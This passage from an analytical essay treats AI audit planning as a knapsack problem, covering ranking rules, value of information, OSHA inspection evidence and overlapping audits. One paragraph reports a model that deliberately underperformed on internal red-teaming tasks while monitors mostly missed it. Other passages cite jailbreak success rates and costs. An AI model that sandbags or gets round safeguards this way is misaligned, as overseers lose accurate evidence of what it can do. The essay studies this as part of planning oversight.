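In the example these numbers are 160, 220, 240 and 280. The loss is therefore always smaller than the value of the first audit that didn't fit, and the planner can calculate the tighter ceiling, 240 in this case, without finding the best plan.

The ceiling often overstates how far the ranking falls short of the best possible total. Martello and Toth (1990), in the chapter *0-1 Knapsack problem*, work through an example with eight items. The first four are worth 265 and the fifth doesn't fit, which gives a ceiling of 295. If the planner skips the fifth item and continues down the list, the sixth fills the remaining space exactly and brings the total to 280, which is optimal. A planner has no reason to stop at the first item that doesn't fit, because continuing can't lower the total.

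A loss limited to one audit's value is still large if that audit is worth more than all the others together. Chekuri and Fox's lecture notes *CS 598CSC* (2009) give a two-item example in which the ranking can do arbitrarily badly. In audit terms, suppose a team has 100 weeks. A one-week check of a shop's chatbot is worth 2, and a 100-week examination of a frontier developer's coding agent is worth 100. The chatbot goes first because its value per week is 2 and the coding agent's is 1. That leaves 99 weeks, too few to examine the coding agent, so the team gets a value of 2 when it could have had 100. With a budget of 1,000 weeks and a 1,000-week examination worth 1,000, it would get 2 instead of 1,000.

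A simple addition to the rule corrects this. The planner compares the ranked plan with the single most valuable audit that the budget can cover, and picks whichever is worth more. This guarantees at least half the value of the best plan. The proof follows from the inequality above, and the University of Cambridge's *Example Class* (2019) sets it out step by step. The best plan is worth less than *G* + *v<sub>s</sub>*, so *G* and *v<sub>s</sub>* can't both be under half of it. If *G* is at least half, the ranked plan meets the guarantee. If *v<sub>s</sub>* is at least half, so is the most valuable single audit, because it is worth at least as much as the misfit.

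Half is a weak guarantee, and in the three-audit example the comparison doesn't help, because the coding agent alone is worth 120 and the ranked plan is worth 160. The guarantee is better when every audit is small relative to the budget. The funded audits and the first misfit together take more weeks than the budget allows, and each funded audit yields at least as much value per week as the misfit. The misfit's share of their combined value is therefore no larger than its share of their combined time. If no audit takes more than 5 percent of the budget, the misfit accounts for less than 5 percent of that value, and Chekuri and Fox show that the ranked plan is then worth at least 95 percent of the best one. The same holds for any other percentage.

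At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated, a first-level audit costs at most 6 percent of a $10 million budget, so ranking is guaranteed to get at least 94 percent of the available value. With second-level audits at $1 million each, the guarantee falls to 90 percent. A team with $1.2 million gets almost no assurance from this result, because one second-level audit would use five-sixths of its budget. It should instead compare the few combinations of audits it can afford.

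### What the ranking loses in practice

These are worst cases, and the average case is much better. Dawes (2025), in *An O(nlogn) approximate knapsack algorithm*, drew values and costs at random and measured how far the ranked plan could be from the best one if the planner stopped at the first item that didn't fit. He ran 1,000 trials for each combination of list length and number of items that fit into the knapsack.

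| Items that fit | Average maximum loss |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10.8% |
| 50 | 1.09% |
| 500 | 0.11% |

The figures are very close to 0.5/*k*, where *k* is the number of items that fit, because the plan is missing about half of one item on average, out of *k* items of roughly equal value. They are upper limits, since Dawes compared the ranked plan with the divisible ceiling, not the true best plan. By this formula, a body that can afford ten audits would lose up to 5 percent on average, and one that can afford 33 would lose up to 1.5 percent.

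Theory also supports this. *Expected Performance and Worst Case Scenario Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Method* (Morales and Martínez, 2020) cites a proof by Calvin and Leung that, on random problems, the gap between the ranked plan and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of items on the list. Quadrupling the number of items therefore roughly halves the gap.

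Random problems favor the ranking, though. Dawes drew each item's value independently of its cost, so some items were clearly better value for their cost than others. The most dangerous AI systems probably also have among the highest audit costs. If value rises in proportion to cost, all the densities are nearly equal and the order of the list means very little. The result then depends on how well the costs fit together within the budget, as it did with the 20-week and 30-week audits.

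### Finding the best plan exactly

A planner who worries about this can find the best plan. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every case, however large the numbers. But Morales and Martínez mention that it has a reputation as one of the "easy to solve" NP-hard problems.

The standard method is dynamic programming. For the three audits, the planner makes a table with a row for each system and a column for each possible budget from 0 to 50 weeks. Each cell holds the best value that the systems considered so far can give within that budget. To fill in the last cell, the planner has only two options to compare:

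- Leave out the coding agent. The best plan for the other two systems with 50 weeks is worth 160.
- Audit the coding agent, for 120. That leaves 20 weeks, and the table already shows that the best use of 20 weeks on the other two systems is worth 100. The total is 220.

The answer is 220, and the planner found it without listing every combination. A thousand systems and a budget of 5,000 weeks would need a table of 5 million cells, which a laptop can fill easily. Chekuri and Fox also describe a version that rounds the values first and gives up only a small fraction of the total value, chosen in advance. Rounding does little harm here because nobody knows the value of an audit to three digits.

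Approximate methods are faster still. Dawes's own algorithm handles 1,000 items in under a millisecond. It came within about 0.02 percent of the best answer on 2,977 problems that other researchers had built to be difficult, which averaged 794 items each.

The main reason to use the ranking is that audit bodies often don't know their budget in advance. Suppose the team above starts the year with 30 weeks. The best plan is to audit the tutoring app and the hiring tool, which matches the ranking. In March the team gets another 20 weeks. The best plan for 50 weeks leaves out the tutoring app, but the team may have finished auditing it in February. With a ranking, the team can use the extra weeks to continue down the list. A ranking is also easier to explain to a developer who wants to know why the auditors chose them and not a competitor.

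A sensible compromise is to use the ranking for the top of the list and an exact solver for the last few places, where the two plans tend to differ most. With a few dozen audits, the ranking loses perhaps 1 or 2 percent on average compared with the exact solution, and errors in the estimated values are likely to be many times larger.

### What the ranking takes for granted

These guarantees all assume that the planner's numbers are correct and stay correct while the auditors work. They depend on five conditions, and Cacchiani and colleagues list a variant of the knapsack problem for each in their survey.

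| Condition | How auditing can break it | Variant for that case |
|---|---|---|
| The values are known | The audit is partly meant to find out how dangerous the system is | Robust |
| The costs are known | The developer delays access, or a finding needs more work | Robust |
| Each audit's value is independent of the others | Two products run on the same model | Quadratic, which adds a value for each pair |
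| There is one period | A new system appears after the money has gone | Online, where items arrive one at a time |
| Nobody reacts | Developers change their behaviour when they learn how the ranking works | Bilevel, where one party chooses in response to another |

The first condition is weaker than it looks, because the estimates don't have to be certain. If the planner wants to avert as much harm as possible on average and fixes the plan in advance, the expected value of each audit is enough. An audit with a one in ten chance of averting 1,000 units of harm counts as 100, and the expected total is still the sum of these expected values. The estimates do have to be right on average, which is a demanding requirement.

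Costs are different because the budget is a hard limit. The plan worth 220 in the example uses all 50 weeks. If the coding agent's audit takes 33 weeks instead of 30, the team runs out of time before finishing, and an unfinished audit may be worth nothing. The ranked plan is worth only 160 but has 20 weeks to spare. A planner who knows that audits tend to overrun might want a plan between these two in value and spare time. One robust version of the knapsack problem is to find the most valuable plan that stays within the budget even if a chosen number of items cost more than expected.

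The ranking also needs a single unit of cost. As Stein and colleagues pointed out, different audits need different specialists. Suppose the 50 weeks are really 40 weeks of a machine-learning engineer and 10 weeks of a biologist. An audit that needs 5 weeks of each uses an eighth of the engineer's time and half of the biologist's. Dividing its value by ten weeks hides this difference, so a planner who ranks by that ratio could use up the biologist's time on the first two audits. This is a multidimensional knapsack problem, in which each item uses several limited resources. The planner can still rank the audits, but only after deciding how much more a biologist's week should count than an engineer's.

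The one-period condition is a problem for teams that audit systems as they come out. If a team spends its whole budget on the best audits available in January, it can't fund a more valuable one in March. It could fund only audits above a minimum value density, but the right minimum depends on what developers will release later in the year. Density also doesn't account for urgency. Two audits may have the same value per week, even if one could wait until summer and the other is only useful before a product goes on sale.

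### A simulated AI supervisor

The closest test of these ideas in AI is a simulation in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025). In it, experts and members of the public send a supervisor more reports of general-purpose AI risks and incidents than it can process, so it must choose which ones to process. Choosing which systems to audit on a fixed budget is the same kind of problem.

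Each simulated report has a damage (how much harm the problem could do), an accessibility (roughly, how easy the problem is to reach or exploit) and a cost of processing. The first two combine into a priority score:

$$\text{priority} = \log(1 + \text{accessibility} \times \text{damage}).$$

Cebrian and colleagues compared four policies, with 100 runs of each at 50 percent capacity.

| Policy | Which reports the supervisor processes | Mean damage of processed reports |
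|---|---|---|
| Priority | Those with the highest scores | 559 |
| Diversity | High scores, balanced against coverage of different types of risk | 458 |
| Random | Any, by lot | 205 |
| First come, first served | The earliest to arrive | 181 |

In the simulation, the priority policy looks about three times as good as selecting reports without prioritizing them. Some advantage was certain in advance, because damage is part of the score, so choosing high-scoring reports raises the damage of the chosen reports. The size of the advantage depends on the distributions from which the simulation drew its reports. It is large when a few reports are far worse than the rest and small when most are similar. Cebrian and colleagues assumed these distributions, so the factor of three reflects their assumptions and isn't a forecast for a real supervisor.

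Random selection and first come, first served both ignore damage, so they should do equally well unless early reports differ from late ones. Their means are 24 units apart, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The gap between either of them and the priority policy is much larger.

The priority policy also may not have used value density. Cebrian and colleagues define it with a knapsack formula that accounts for costs, but they describe the selection as a ranking by score. The results fit a ranking by score better. Reports processed under the priority policy had a mean cost of 11.18, against 8.60 without prioritisation, whereas dividing scores by costs would normally select reports with below-average costs.

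Dividing by cost could still favour expensive reports if damage rose much faster than cost, but the logarithm in the score all but rules this out. Suppose accessibility times damage is 100 for one report and 10,000 for another. Their scores, using natural logarithms, are about 4.6 and 9.2. The second problem is a hundred times worse, but its score is only twice as high, so it would rank below the first if it cost more than twice as much to process. The logarithm does not affect a plain ranking by score, because it leaves the order unchanged. Once the planner divides by cost, however, it pushes the supervisor towards cheap reports about minor problems. An audit body that copied this score and then divided it by cost would get a much worse ranking than it expected. It should divide the harm itself by the cost, without the logarithm.

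Mean damage per report also overstates the priority policy's advantage, because the policy selects costlier reports. If capacity is a limit on total cost, a supervisor following it can handle about 23 percent fewer reports. Dividing mean damage by mean cost reduces the advantage from about three times to a little over two.

The diversity policy kept 82 percent of the priority policy's mean damage while covering more types of risk. The exact figure, like the other results here, depends on the assumed distributions, but it suggests that an audit body might be able to broaden its coverage without losing most of the benefit of ranking.

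### When reporters notice who gets ignored

Cebrian and colleagues then let the supervisor's choices affect which reports arrive later. People send more reports when theirs get attention and lose interest when they are ignored. Both the priority and the diversity policies did well on the serious risks that experts identified, but they could neglect systemic problems reported by the wider community. Over time, this neglect amplified some kinds of reporting and discouraged others.

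Suppose experts and ordinary users each send 100 reports, and the supervisor can process 100 in total. The experts' reports have higher scores, so the supervisor processes 80 of theirs and 20 from users. Each group's next batch is 50 reports plus one for every report the supervisor processed last time, so the experts now send 130 and the users send 70. Anyone looking at the incoming reports would conclude that the problems experts worry about were nearly twice as common as the ones users run into, although the problems themselves had not changed. If the supervisor then used the number of reports to set priorities, the gap would grow again.

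Cebrian and colleagues built this response into the model, so the simulation can't show whether real people behave this way or how strongly. The response is plausible enough, though, and it matters for an audit ranking that uses incident reports as an indicator. It also shows a weakness in the diversity policy, which can cover every type of risk and still leave out some types of reporter. A planner who wants to protect ordinary users' reports would need to reserve some capacity for them.

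The last part of the work uses WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations between users and ChatGPT. This is an improvement on invented reports, but the dataset doesn't include the harm each conversation caused or the time a supervisor would need to deal with it. Cebrian and colleagues calculated both from toxicity scores. These scores automatically rate how offensive or abusive a text is, so a polite request for help with a dangerous pathogen could easily score lower than an insult.

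Using one source for both numbers also makes cost and damage related by construction, but a planner who divides one by the other needs to know whether they are related in practice. The WildChat test shows that the policies can run on a large set of real conversations. Learning whether ranking averts more harm would require following up both the reports that the supervisor processed and those it ignored, and counting what happened afterwards.

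## What an audit is worth, and why it differs from risk

The *v* in the knapsack formula is the harm that an audit averts. Auditing a very dangerous system can be a poor use of time if everybody already knows about its faults or if its developer will ignore the report. The supervisor in the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues instead ranked reports by how bad the reported problem was, and a vulnerability score ranks AI systems in much the same way.

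### The factors of an audit's value

A planner can estimate the value of an audit by multiplying five factors:

$$v = E \times p \times d \times a \times s$$

- *E* is the exposure, meaning the harm that a serious fault would cause if it stayed in the system.
- *p* is the chance that the system has a serious fault nobody has yet discovered.
- *d* is the chance that the auditors find the fault if it is there.
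- *a* is the chance that someone acts on the finding.
- *s* is the share of the harm that this action removes.

The first two factors multiplied together give the risk from undiscovered faults. The other three depend on the auditors, the developer and whoever can put pressure on the developer. Here are two invented systems, with harm in arbitrary units:

| | Companion chatbot | Hospital scheduling assistant |
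|---|---|---|
| Exposure, *E* | 1,000 | 400 |
| Chance of a fault, *p* | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of finding it, *d* | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Chance of action, *a* | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Share of harm removed, *s* | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Risk, *E* × *p*** | 800 | 200 |
| **Value of the audit** | 36 | 86 |

The chatbot poses four times the risk of the hospital assistant, but its developer rarely acts on reports, so auditing the hospital assistant averts more than twice as much harm.

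Low values of *a* do occur. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, 98 to 100 percent of the time. A jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) published for the previous model still worked unchanged. Any vulnerability indicator would rank this model near the top. But the fault was already public, and the developer had either missed it or left it alone, so another audit reporting it would avert little harm unless the auditors could force a repair.

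FAR.AI later compared four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked across every domain tested. The testers found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. FAR.AI suggests that governments could use its minimum standard for safeguards to direct limited testing budgets to the models that need the most scrutiny. That makes sense for cheap tests, but it is a weaker argument for sending a full audit team to the worst model, because a fault that costs $58 to find doesn't need months of expert work. Every weakness FAR.AI found also belongs to a known class of attack with existing defences, so *d* and *s* are both probably high, though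 *a* remains uncertain.

### When an audit decides whether to restrict a system

The five-factor formula assumes that a faulty system stays in use unless an audit leads to a repair. A regulator will sometimes restrict a worrying system without auditing it, and this changes which audits are valuable.

Suppose the regulator has two options, to let a system run or to restrict it. A faulty system that keeps running causes harm *H*. Restricting a sound system costs its users a benefit *B*. Without an audit, letting the system run has an expected cost of *pH*, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. The regulator picks the cheaper option. A perfect audit would reveal whether the system is faulty, so the regulator would always choose correctly and lose nothing. The value of the audit is therefore the loss it prevents:

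$$v = \min\big(pH,\ (1-p)B\big).$$

Economists call this the value of information. If *H* and *B* are both 100, auditing a system with a 95 percent chance of a fault is worth only 5. The regulator would restrict that system without an audit, so the audit helps only in the one case in twenty where the system is sound. Auditing a system with a 50 percent chance of a fault is worth 50, so a planner who ranked the two systems by *p* would start with the less valuable audit.

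An audit is worth most when the two options have the same expected loss, at *p* = *B*/(*H* + *B*), which is 50 percent only if *H* and *B* are equal. If a fault would do 900 units of harm and the benefit is still 100, the peak is at a 10 percent chance of a fault. Severe possible harm therefore makes it more valuable to audit systems that look fairly safe, because a regulator might wrongly leave them alone.

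In the opposite case, the system stays in use whatever its score, and only an audit can trigger a fix. A perfect audit followed by a complete fix is then worth *pH*, which rises steadily with *p*.

| Chance of a fault | Audit informs the decision, *H* = 100, *B* = 100 | Audit informs the decision, *H* = 900, *B* = 100 | Only an audit triggers a fix, *H* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 45 | 5 |
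| 10% | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 5 | 95 |

An audit of the same 95 percent system is worth 5 in one case and 95 in the other, so a planner needs to know what will happen to each system without an audit. Most systems on an audit list are already on the market, and developers seldom withdraw a popular product because of a score, so the last column is probably the better guide for these systems. The value-of-information formula is better suited to decisions made before release, or to a regulator able and willing to restrict products on suspicion.

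Imperfect audits make the difference larger. Suppose auditors find 60 percent of faults and never report one that isn't there, and *H* and *B* are again 100. At *p* = 0.5, the regulator restricts the system if the auditors find a fault and otherwise lets it run. The expected loss from missed faults is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. Without the audit the expected loss is 50, so the audit is worth 30.

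At *p* = 0.95 the same audit is worth nothing, because the regulator will restrict the system whatever the auditors report. Even if they find no fault, the chance that the system has one is still 88 percent. A clean report could change the decision only if the auditors caught about 95 percent of faults, so a less thorough audit of such a system is not worth doing.

### What happened when inspectors drew lots

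Nobody has measured the five factors for AI audits. In workplace safety, researchers have measured the final result, the harm an inspection averts, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose some inspections by lottery. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lottery to estimate how many injuries an inspection prevents and whether OSHA could have prevented more by inspecting different workplaces.

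OSHA ran the programme from 1999 to 2014. Each year it put the roughly 3,500 surveyed workplaces with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 or so on a secondary one. An area office that couldn't inspect its whole list entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software selected that many workplaces at random. The selected and unselected workplaces were therefore similar on average, apart from the inspections. The sample, described in Johnson and colleagues' appendix, covers the lists from 2001 to 2010 and includes 6,977 cases in which a workplace was selected and 9,164 in which it wasn't.

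On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep somebody off work) over five years, a fall of 9 percent. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of each injury at $53,529, so the benefit of an inspection was about $125,000, roughly 35 times what it cost OSHA.

The analysis the researchers specified in advance gave a smaller effect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* puts it at 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). This estimate is conservative, because about a quarter of the workplaces that the lottery passed over had an inspection within three years anyway. At the same cost per injury, preventing 0.8 injuries would still be worth about $43,000, or 13 times the $3,400 price of an inspection.

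Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA would have achieved with the same number of inspections under other rules. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| Which workplaces OSHA inspects | Injuries averted, relative to the real programme |
|---|---|
| Real programme: high injury rate two years earlier, then a lottery | 1.0 |
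| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 |
| Most predicted injuries | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | 2.2 |

The last two rows, ranking by risk and ranking by value, are almost equal. In one of the appendix's tests, ranking by risk had the higher estimates. Among workplaces on the 2007–2010 lists, it averted 0.79 or 0.97 injuries a year per selected workplace, depending on which years of data had trained the model, while ranking by predicted effect averted 0.59 or 0.66. The standard errors were around 0.3, so neither rule was clearly better.

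This partly supports the audit proposal. If inspections cut injuries by a similar percentage everywhere, they prevent the most where there are the most injuries. In the five-factor formula, this means *d*, *a* and *s* are about the same for every system, so ranking by *E* × *p* gives the right order. But OSHA inspectors follow similar procedures at every site and can issue fines, while AI auditors' access and powers differ greatly between developers, so their *d* and *a* probably vary much more.

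The OSHA comparison also held the number of inspections fixed and ignored differences in their cost. The real programme used injuries per 100 full-time workers, whereas the predictions were of total injuries, which tends to favour large workplaces. Larger sites probably take longer to inspect, so some of the doubling might disappear if the comparison used injuries averted per dollar.

Most of the improvement came simply from looking at four years of injuries instead of one. As Conversable Economist points out, a workplace can have one terrible year, fix the cause, and still be near the top of the list when an inspector arrives. Similarly, an AI developer that has just had a widely reported incident may already have repaired the fault that would make an audit valuable.

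Conversable Economist also describes a mistake in American tax audits. The tax authority favours cases where wrongdoing is easy to prove, so it audits many people on low incomes, even though there is little money to recover from them. Nine audits of very rich people might find nothing and the tenth might bring in $500,000. An AI audit body that judged its staff by the number of faults they found would have the same incentive to collect easy-to-find jailbreaks.

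### Is risk a good enough substitute?

The OSHA result may not carry over to other fields. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two approaches using data from five randomised trials. The trials tested grants for poor families in India, job training, a licorice solution for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a lot among people with the same risk.

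Sharma and Wilder let their model see part of the outcomes in advance to imitate very good estimates. Choosing people by expected benefit then did much better than choosing them by risk, and it often remained better when the researchers deliberately biased the data. But with only the information the trials had collected, the estimates of benefit were usually too poor for this advantage to be reliable.

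Risk can also be a very poor guide. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) studied reminders sent to students about applying for financial aid and found that targeting the students least likely to apply "does very poorly". Presumably many of them were not going to apply with or without a reminder. The counterpart in auditing is a developer who does not respond to audit findings.

Predictions of risk have one large practical advantage, which is that somebody can check them. Johnson and colleagues could compare predicted injuries with the injuries that later occurred at workplaces without an inspection. They had no such check on the predicted effect for a single workplace, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. Estimating effects needs a comparison group, and AI auditors don't have one. For now, a planner could start from a risk estimate and mark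 it down where there is specific evidence that an audit would change little, such as a fault that is already public or a developer with a record of ignoring reports. (The risk estimate may itself be badly wrong, which is a separate problem.)

### How deep should an audit go?

So far each audit has had one cost and one value. But *d*, the chance of finding a fault, depends on how long the auditors work, and the relationship differs between tests.

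Some of the best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which gave AI agents hacking tasks and varied how many tokens, or pieces of text, they could process. Auditors often want to know whether a system *can* do something dangerous, and the answer may depend on how much they let it try. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many extra tokens. Returns diminished, but raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens still let the agents solve about another 8 percent of the tasks.

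Other tests can be completed only above a threshold budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an auditor who stopped at 20 million would have concluded that none of them could do it. On a healthcare benchmark, by contrast, every model levelled off within its usual budget, so more tokens would have been wasted. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving.

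Any such minimum will need frequent updates. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that, by December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

Human experts face a similar problem when they attack a model's safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but finding one for biological misuse took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

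Suppose experts take ten minutes on average to break the older model. The newer one takes 40 times as long, or nearly seven hours. If the experts are equally likely to succeed in any minute of work, a three-hour test will almost certainly break the older model but has only about a 36 percent chance of breaking the newer one. Both models have the fault, but auditors who spent three hours on each would probably find it only in the older one.

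Using AI for red-teaming could make long audits cheaper, but it also makes it harder to judge how much work was done. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. So an audit log showing 50 million tokens of attacks may overstate how hard the AI tried to break the system.

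### More checks or more cases

A single audit also involves a tradeoff between depth and breadth. *DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied this tradeoff in five AI systems that write programs for three-dimensional design parts. A good program should still work after an engineer changes, say, the diameter of a hole. Yang and colleagues prepared 16 such changes for each task and asked how many to check per program when the total budget is fixed.

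Let *q* be the number of design tasks, *g* the number of programs the system writes for each task, and *k* the number of changes checked per program. The variance of the estimated failure rate, which measures how far it tends to be from the true rate, is

$$\frac{V_{\text{tasks}}}{q} + \frac{V_{\text{programs}}}{q \times g} + \frac{V_{\text{changes}}}{q \times g}\Big(\frac{1}{k} - \frac{1}{16}\Big).$$

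The three *V* values measure how much failure rates vary between tasks, between programs for the same task, and between changes to the same program. Checking all 16 changes reduces the last term to zero, but it uses more of the budget, so *q* or *g* has to fall, which makes the other two terms larger.

Going from 4 checks per program to all 16 raised the squared error of the estimate by 69 percent for one system but cut it by 58 percent for another. Part of the difference comes from how much of the budget each program used. In the first system, writing a program took 1 unit, the same as one check, so the extra checks raised the total per program from 5 units to 17, and the number of programs fell from 184 to 48. In the second, writing a program took 16 units, so the total rose only from 20 to 32, and the extra checks displaced far fewer programs.

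Measurements from a separate set of tasks correctly predicted whether deeper checking would help in 19 of 20 comparisons. But a full set of measurements cost two to nearly six times as much as the evaluation it was meant to improve, and checking all 16 changes for every system did slightly better on average than the tailored plans. An audit body should probably do this kind of tuning only if it will run the same audit many times.

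The study also differs from a safety audit because it concerns the average failure rate of generated design programs, whereas a red team usually looks for the worst failure, and finding one may be enough. A more accurate failure rate doesn't avert harm unless somebody uses it. Still, an auditor of a product that handles many kinds of task faces the same choice between testing one task thoroughly and testing more of them.

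### Where the next week of work should go

Once the depth of an audit can vary, the planner has to decide how much time each system gets, as well as which systems to audit. Let *v<sub>i</sub>*(*h<sub>i</sub>*) be the value of spending *h<sub>i</sub>* weeks on system *i*, and let *T* be the total number of weeks. The planner wants to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i v_i(h_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i h_i \le T.$$

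If returns diminish, the best plan gives every audited system the same marginal value, which is the value of one more week of work on it. As with divisible audits, the planner can reach this plan by swapping time between systems. If another week on one system would avert 5 units of harm and the last week on a second system averted only 3, moving a week from the second to the first gains 2 units. The planner keeps swapping until the marginal values are equal. In symbols, *v<sub>i</sub>*′(*h<sub>i</sub>*) = λ for every system that gets any time, where λ is the value of one extra week of budget. A system gets no time if even its first week is worth less than λ.

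Suppose every ten weeks of work halves the chance that the auditors have missed a fault, and that an audit certain to catch any fault would avert 100 units of harm in system A and 50 in system B.

| Block of ten weeks | Added value in A | Added value in B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 25 |
| Second | 25 | 12.5 |
| Third | 12.5 | 6.25 |

With 30 weeks, the best plan is to spend 20 on A and 10 on B, for a total of 100. Spending all 30 on A, the riskier system, would give 87.5. Adding ten weeks to the best plan would add 12.5 on either system.

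In this example, a system with twice as much at stake as another gets ten more weeks, and one with eight times as much at stake gets 30 more. Dividing time in proportion to risk instead would give far too much to the riskiest systems.

The same reasoning applies to the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed. Suppose a first-level audit of one system costs $500,000 and averts 10 units, a second-level audit of that system costs $1 million and averts 14, and a first-level audit of another system costs $500,000 and averts 5. The second-level audit averts 14 units per million dollars, compared with 10 for the audit of the other system. But upgrading from the first level to the second adds only 4 units for the extra $500,000. The planner should do the two first-level audits, which avert 15 units for the same $1 million.

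The marginal rule fails when an audit must pass a threshold before it yields anything. Suppose the 30-week example also includes a system C, where auditors find nothing in the first 20 weeks but avert 120 units by the end of the thirtieth. A planner who always picks the most valuable next ten weeks will never start on C, because its first ten weeks are worth nothing. Yet spending all 30 weeks on C averts more than the best plan for A and B. Giving each system ten weeks averts only 75 units, the least of these three plans. The planner should treat C as a single 30-week item and compare whole plans, as in the multiple-choice version of the knapsack problem.

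Auditors can also move effort during an audit. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends repeated tests once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57 to 97 percent with no effect on the estimated scores. It requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1 percent of the time, since one rare success may be what the auditors are looking for. The precision needed depends on the decision. If a regulator would restrict a system that succeeds at a dangerous task more than 10 percent of the time, an estimate of 40 to 60 percent is precise enough, and the remaining runs are better used on a system whose estimate is 5 to 15 percent.

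## When audits are worth less together: shared models and shared faults

So far, the value of each audit has not depended on which other systems are audited. It does depend on this when two systems have the same fault, because once auditors have found the fault in one system and somebody has repaired it in both, they have less left to find in the other. Such audits overlap, meaning that they are worth less together than the sum of their separate values.

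Systems can share faults in several ways. Two products may run on the same base model, the general-purpose model that a company adapts for its own use. Two base models may have been trained on the same data, or one may have been trained on the other's outputs. Different developers may use the same safety filter, so a trick that gets past it works on every product behind it. Some attacks written for one model also work on others that have no known connection to it.

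The overlap between audits depends on how the fault is repaired as well as on the fault itself. A company that serves its model over the internet can correct it once for every product that uses it. If the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), other firms hold their own copies and each has to install the correction. Auditing one product prevents no harm in the products of firms that don't install it. Even then, testing another product for the known fault and telling its developer is much cheaper than a full second audit.

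### Five systems and three audits

Suppose systems A, B and C run on the same base model. Auditing any one of them averts 70 units of harm across all three from a fault in the base model, plus 10 units from faults specific to the audited system. Systems D and E have nothing in common with the others or with each other, and auditing either averts 40 units. Each audit costs 1 and the budget is 3.

| System | Value of the audit at the start | Value after an audit of A |
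|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | – |
| B | 80 | 10 |
| C | 80 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 40 |
| E | 40 | 40 |

A planner who ranks the systems only once picks A, B and C. The planner adds up the first column and expects to avert 240 units, but averts only 100 because the shared 70 counts once.

The recomputed greedy rule is to choose the best next audit, then recalculate the value of the remaining ones before choosing again. It also starts with A, but B and C are then worth only 10 each, so D and E come next. The total is 160, the highest possible for any three audits. Unlike the diversity policy in the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, this rule spreads audits out only where they overlap.

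### What the recomputed rule guarantees

Let *f*(*S*) be the harm averted by auditing a set of systems *S*. Audits have diminishing returns if, for every set *S* contained in a larger set *T*, and every system *i* outside *T*,

$$f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \;\ge\; f(T \cup \{i\}) - f(T).$$

An audit never adds more value to a list than it would have added to a shorter part of that list. Mathematicians call a value function with this property submodular. In the example, auditing B adds 80 to an empty list but only 10 to a list that already has A.

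Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that, when all audits cost the same, the recomputed rule always gets at least 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value, or about 63 percent. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026), a survey, covers this result and its extensions. The proof is short. Suppose the budget covers *k* audits and the best plan averts *V*. At any stage, adding all *k* of the best plan's audits to those already chosen would bring the total to at least *V*. Because returns diminish, at least one of them must close 1/*k* of the remaining gap by itself, and the rule picks an audit that does at least as well. After *k* choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of *V*, so

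$$f(\text{chosen audits}) \;\ge\; \Big[1 - \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\big)^k\Big] V \;>\; \big(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\big) V.$$

The guarantee is 70 percent of the best possible value with three audits and 65 percent with ten. The proof also assumes that an extra audit never does harm. A static ranking guarantees only 1/*k* of the best possible value, or a tenth with ten audits, because all *k* of its choices might find the same fault.

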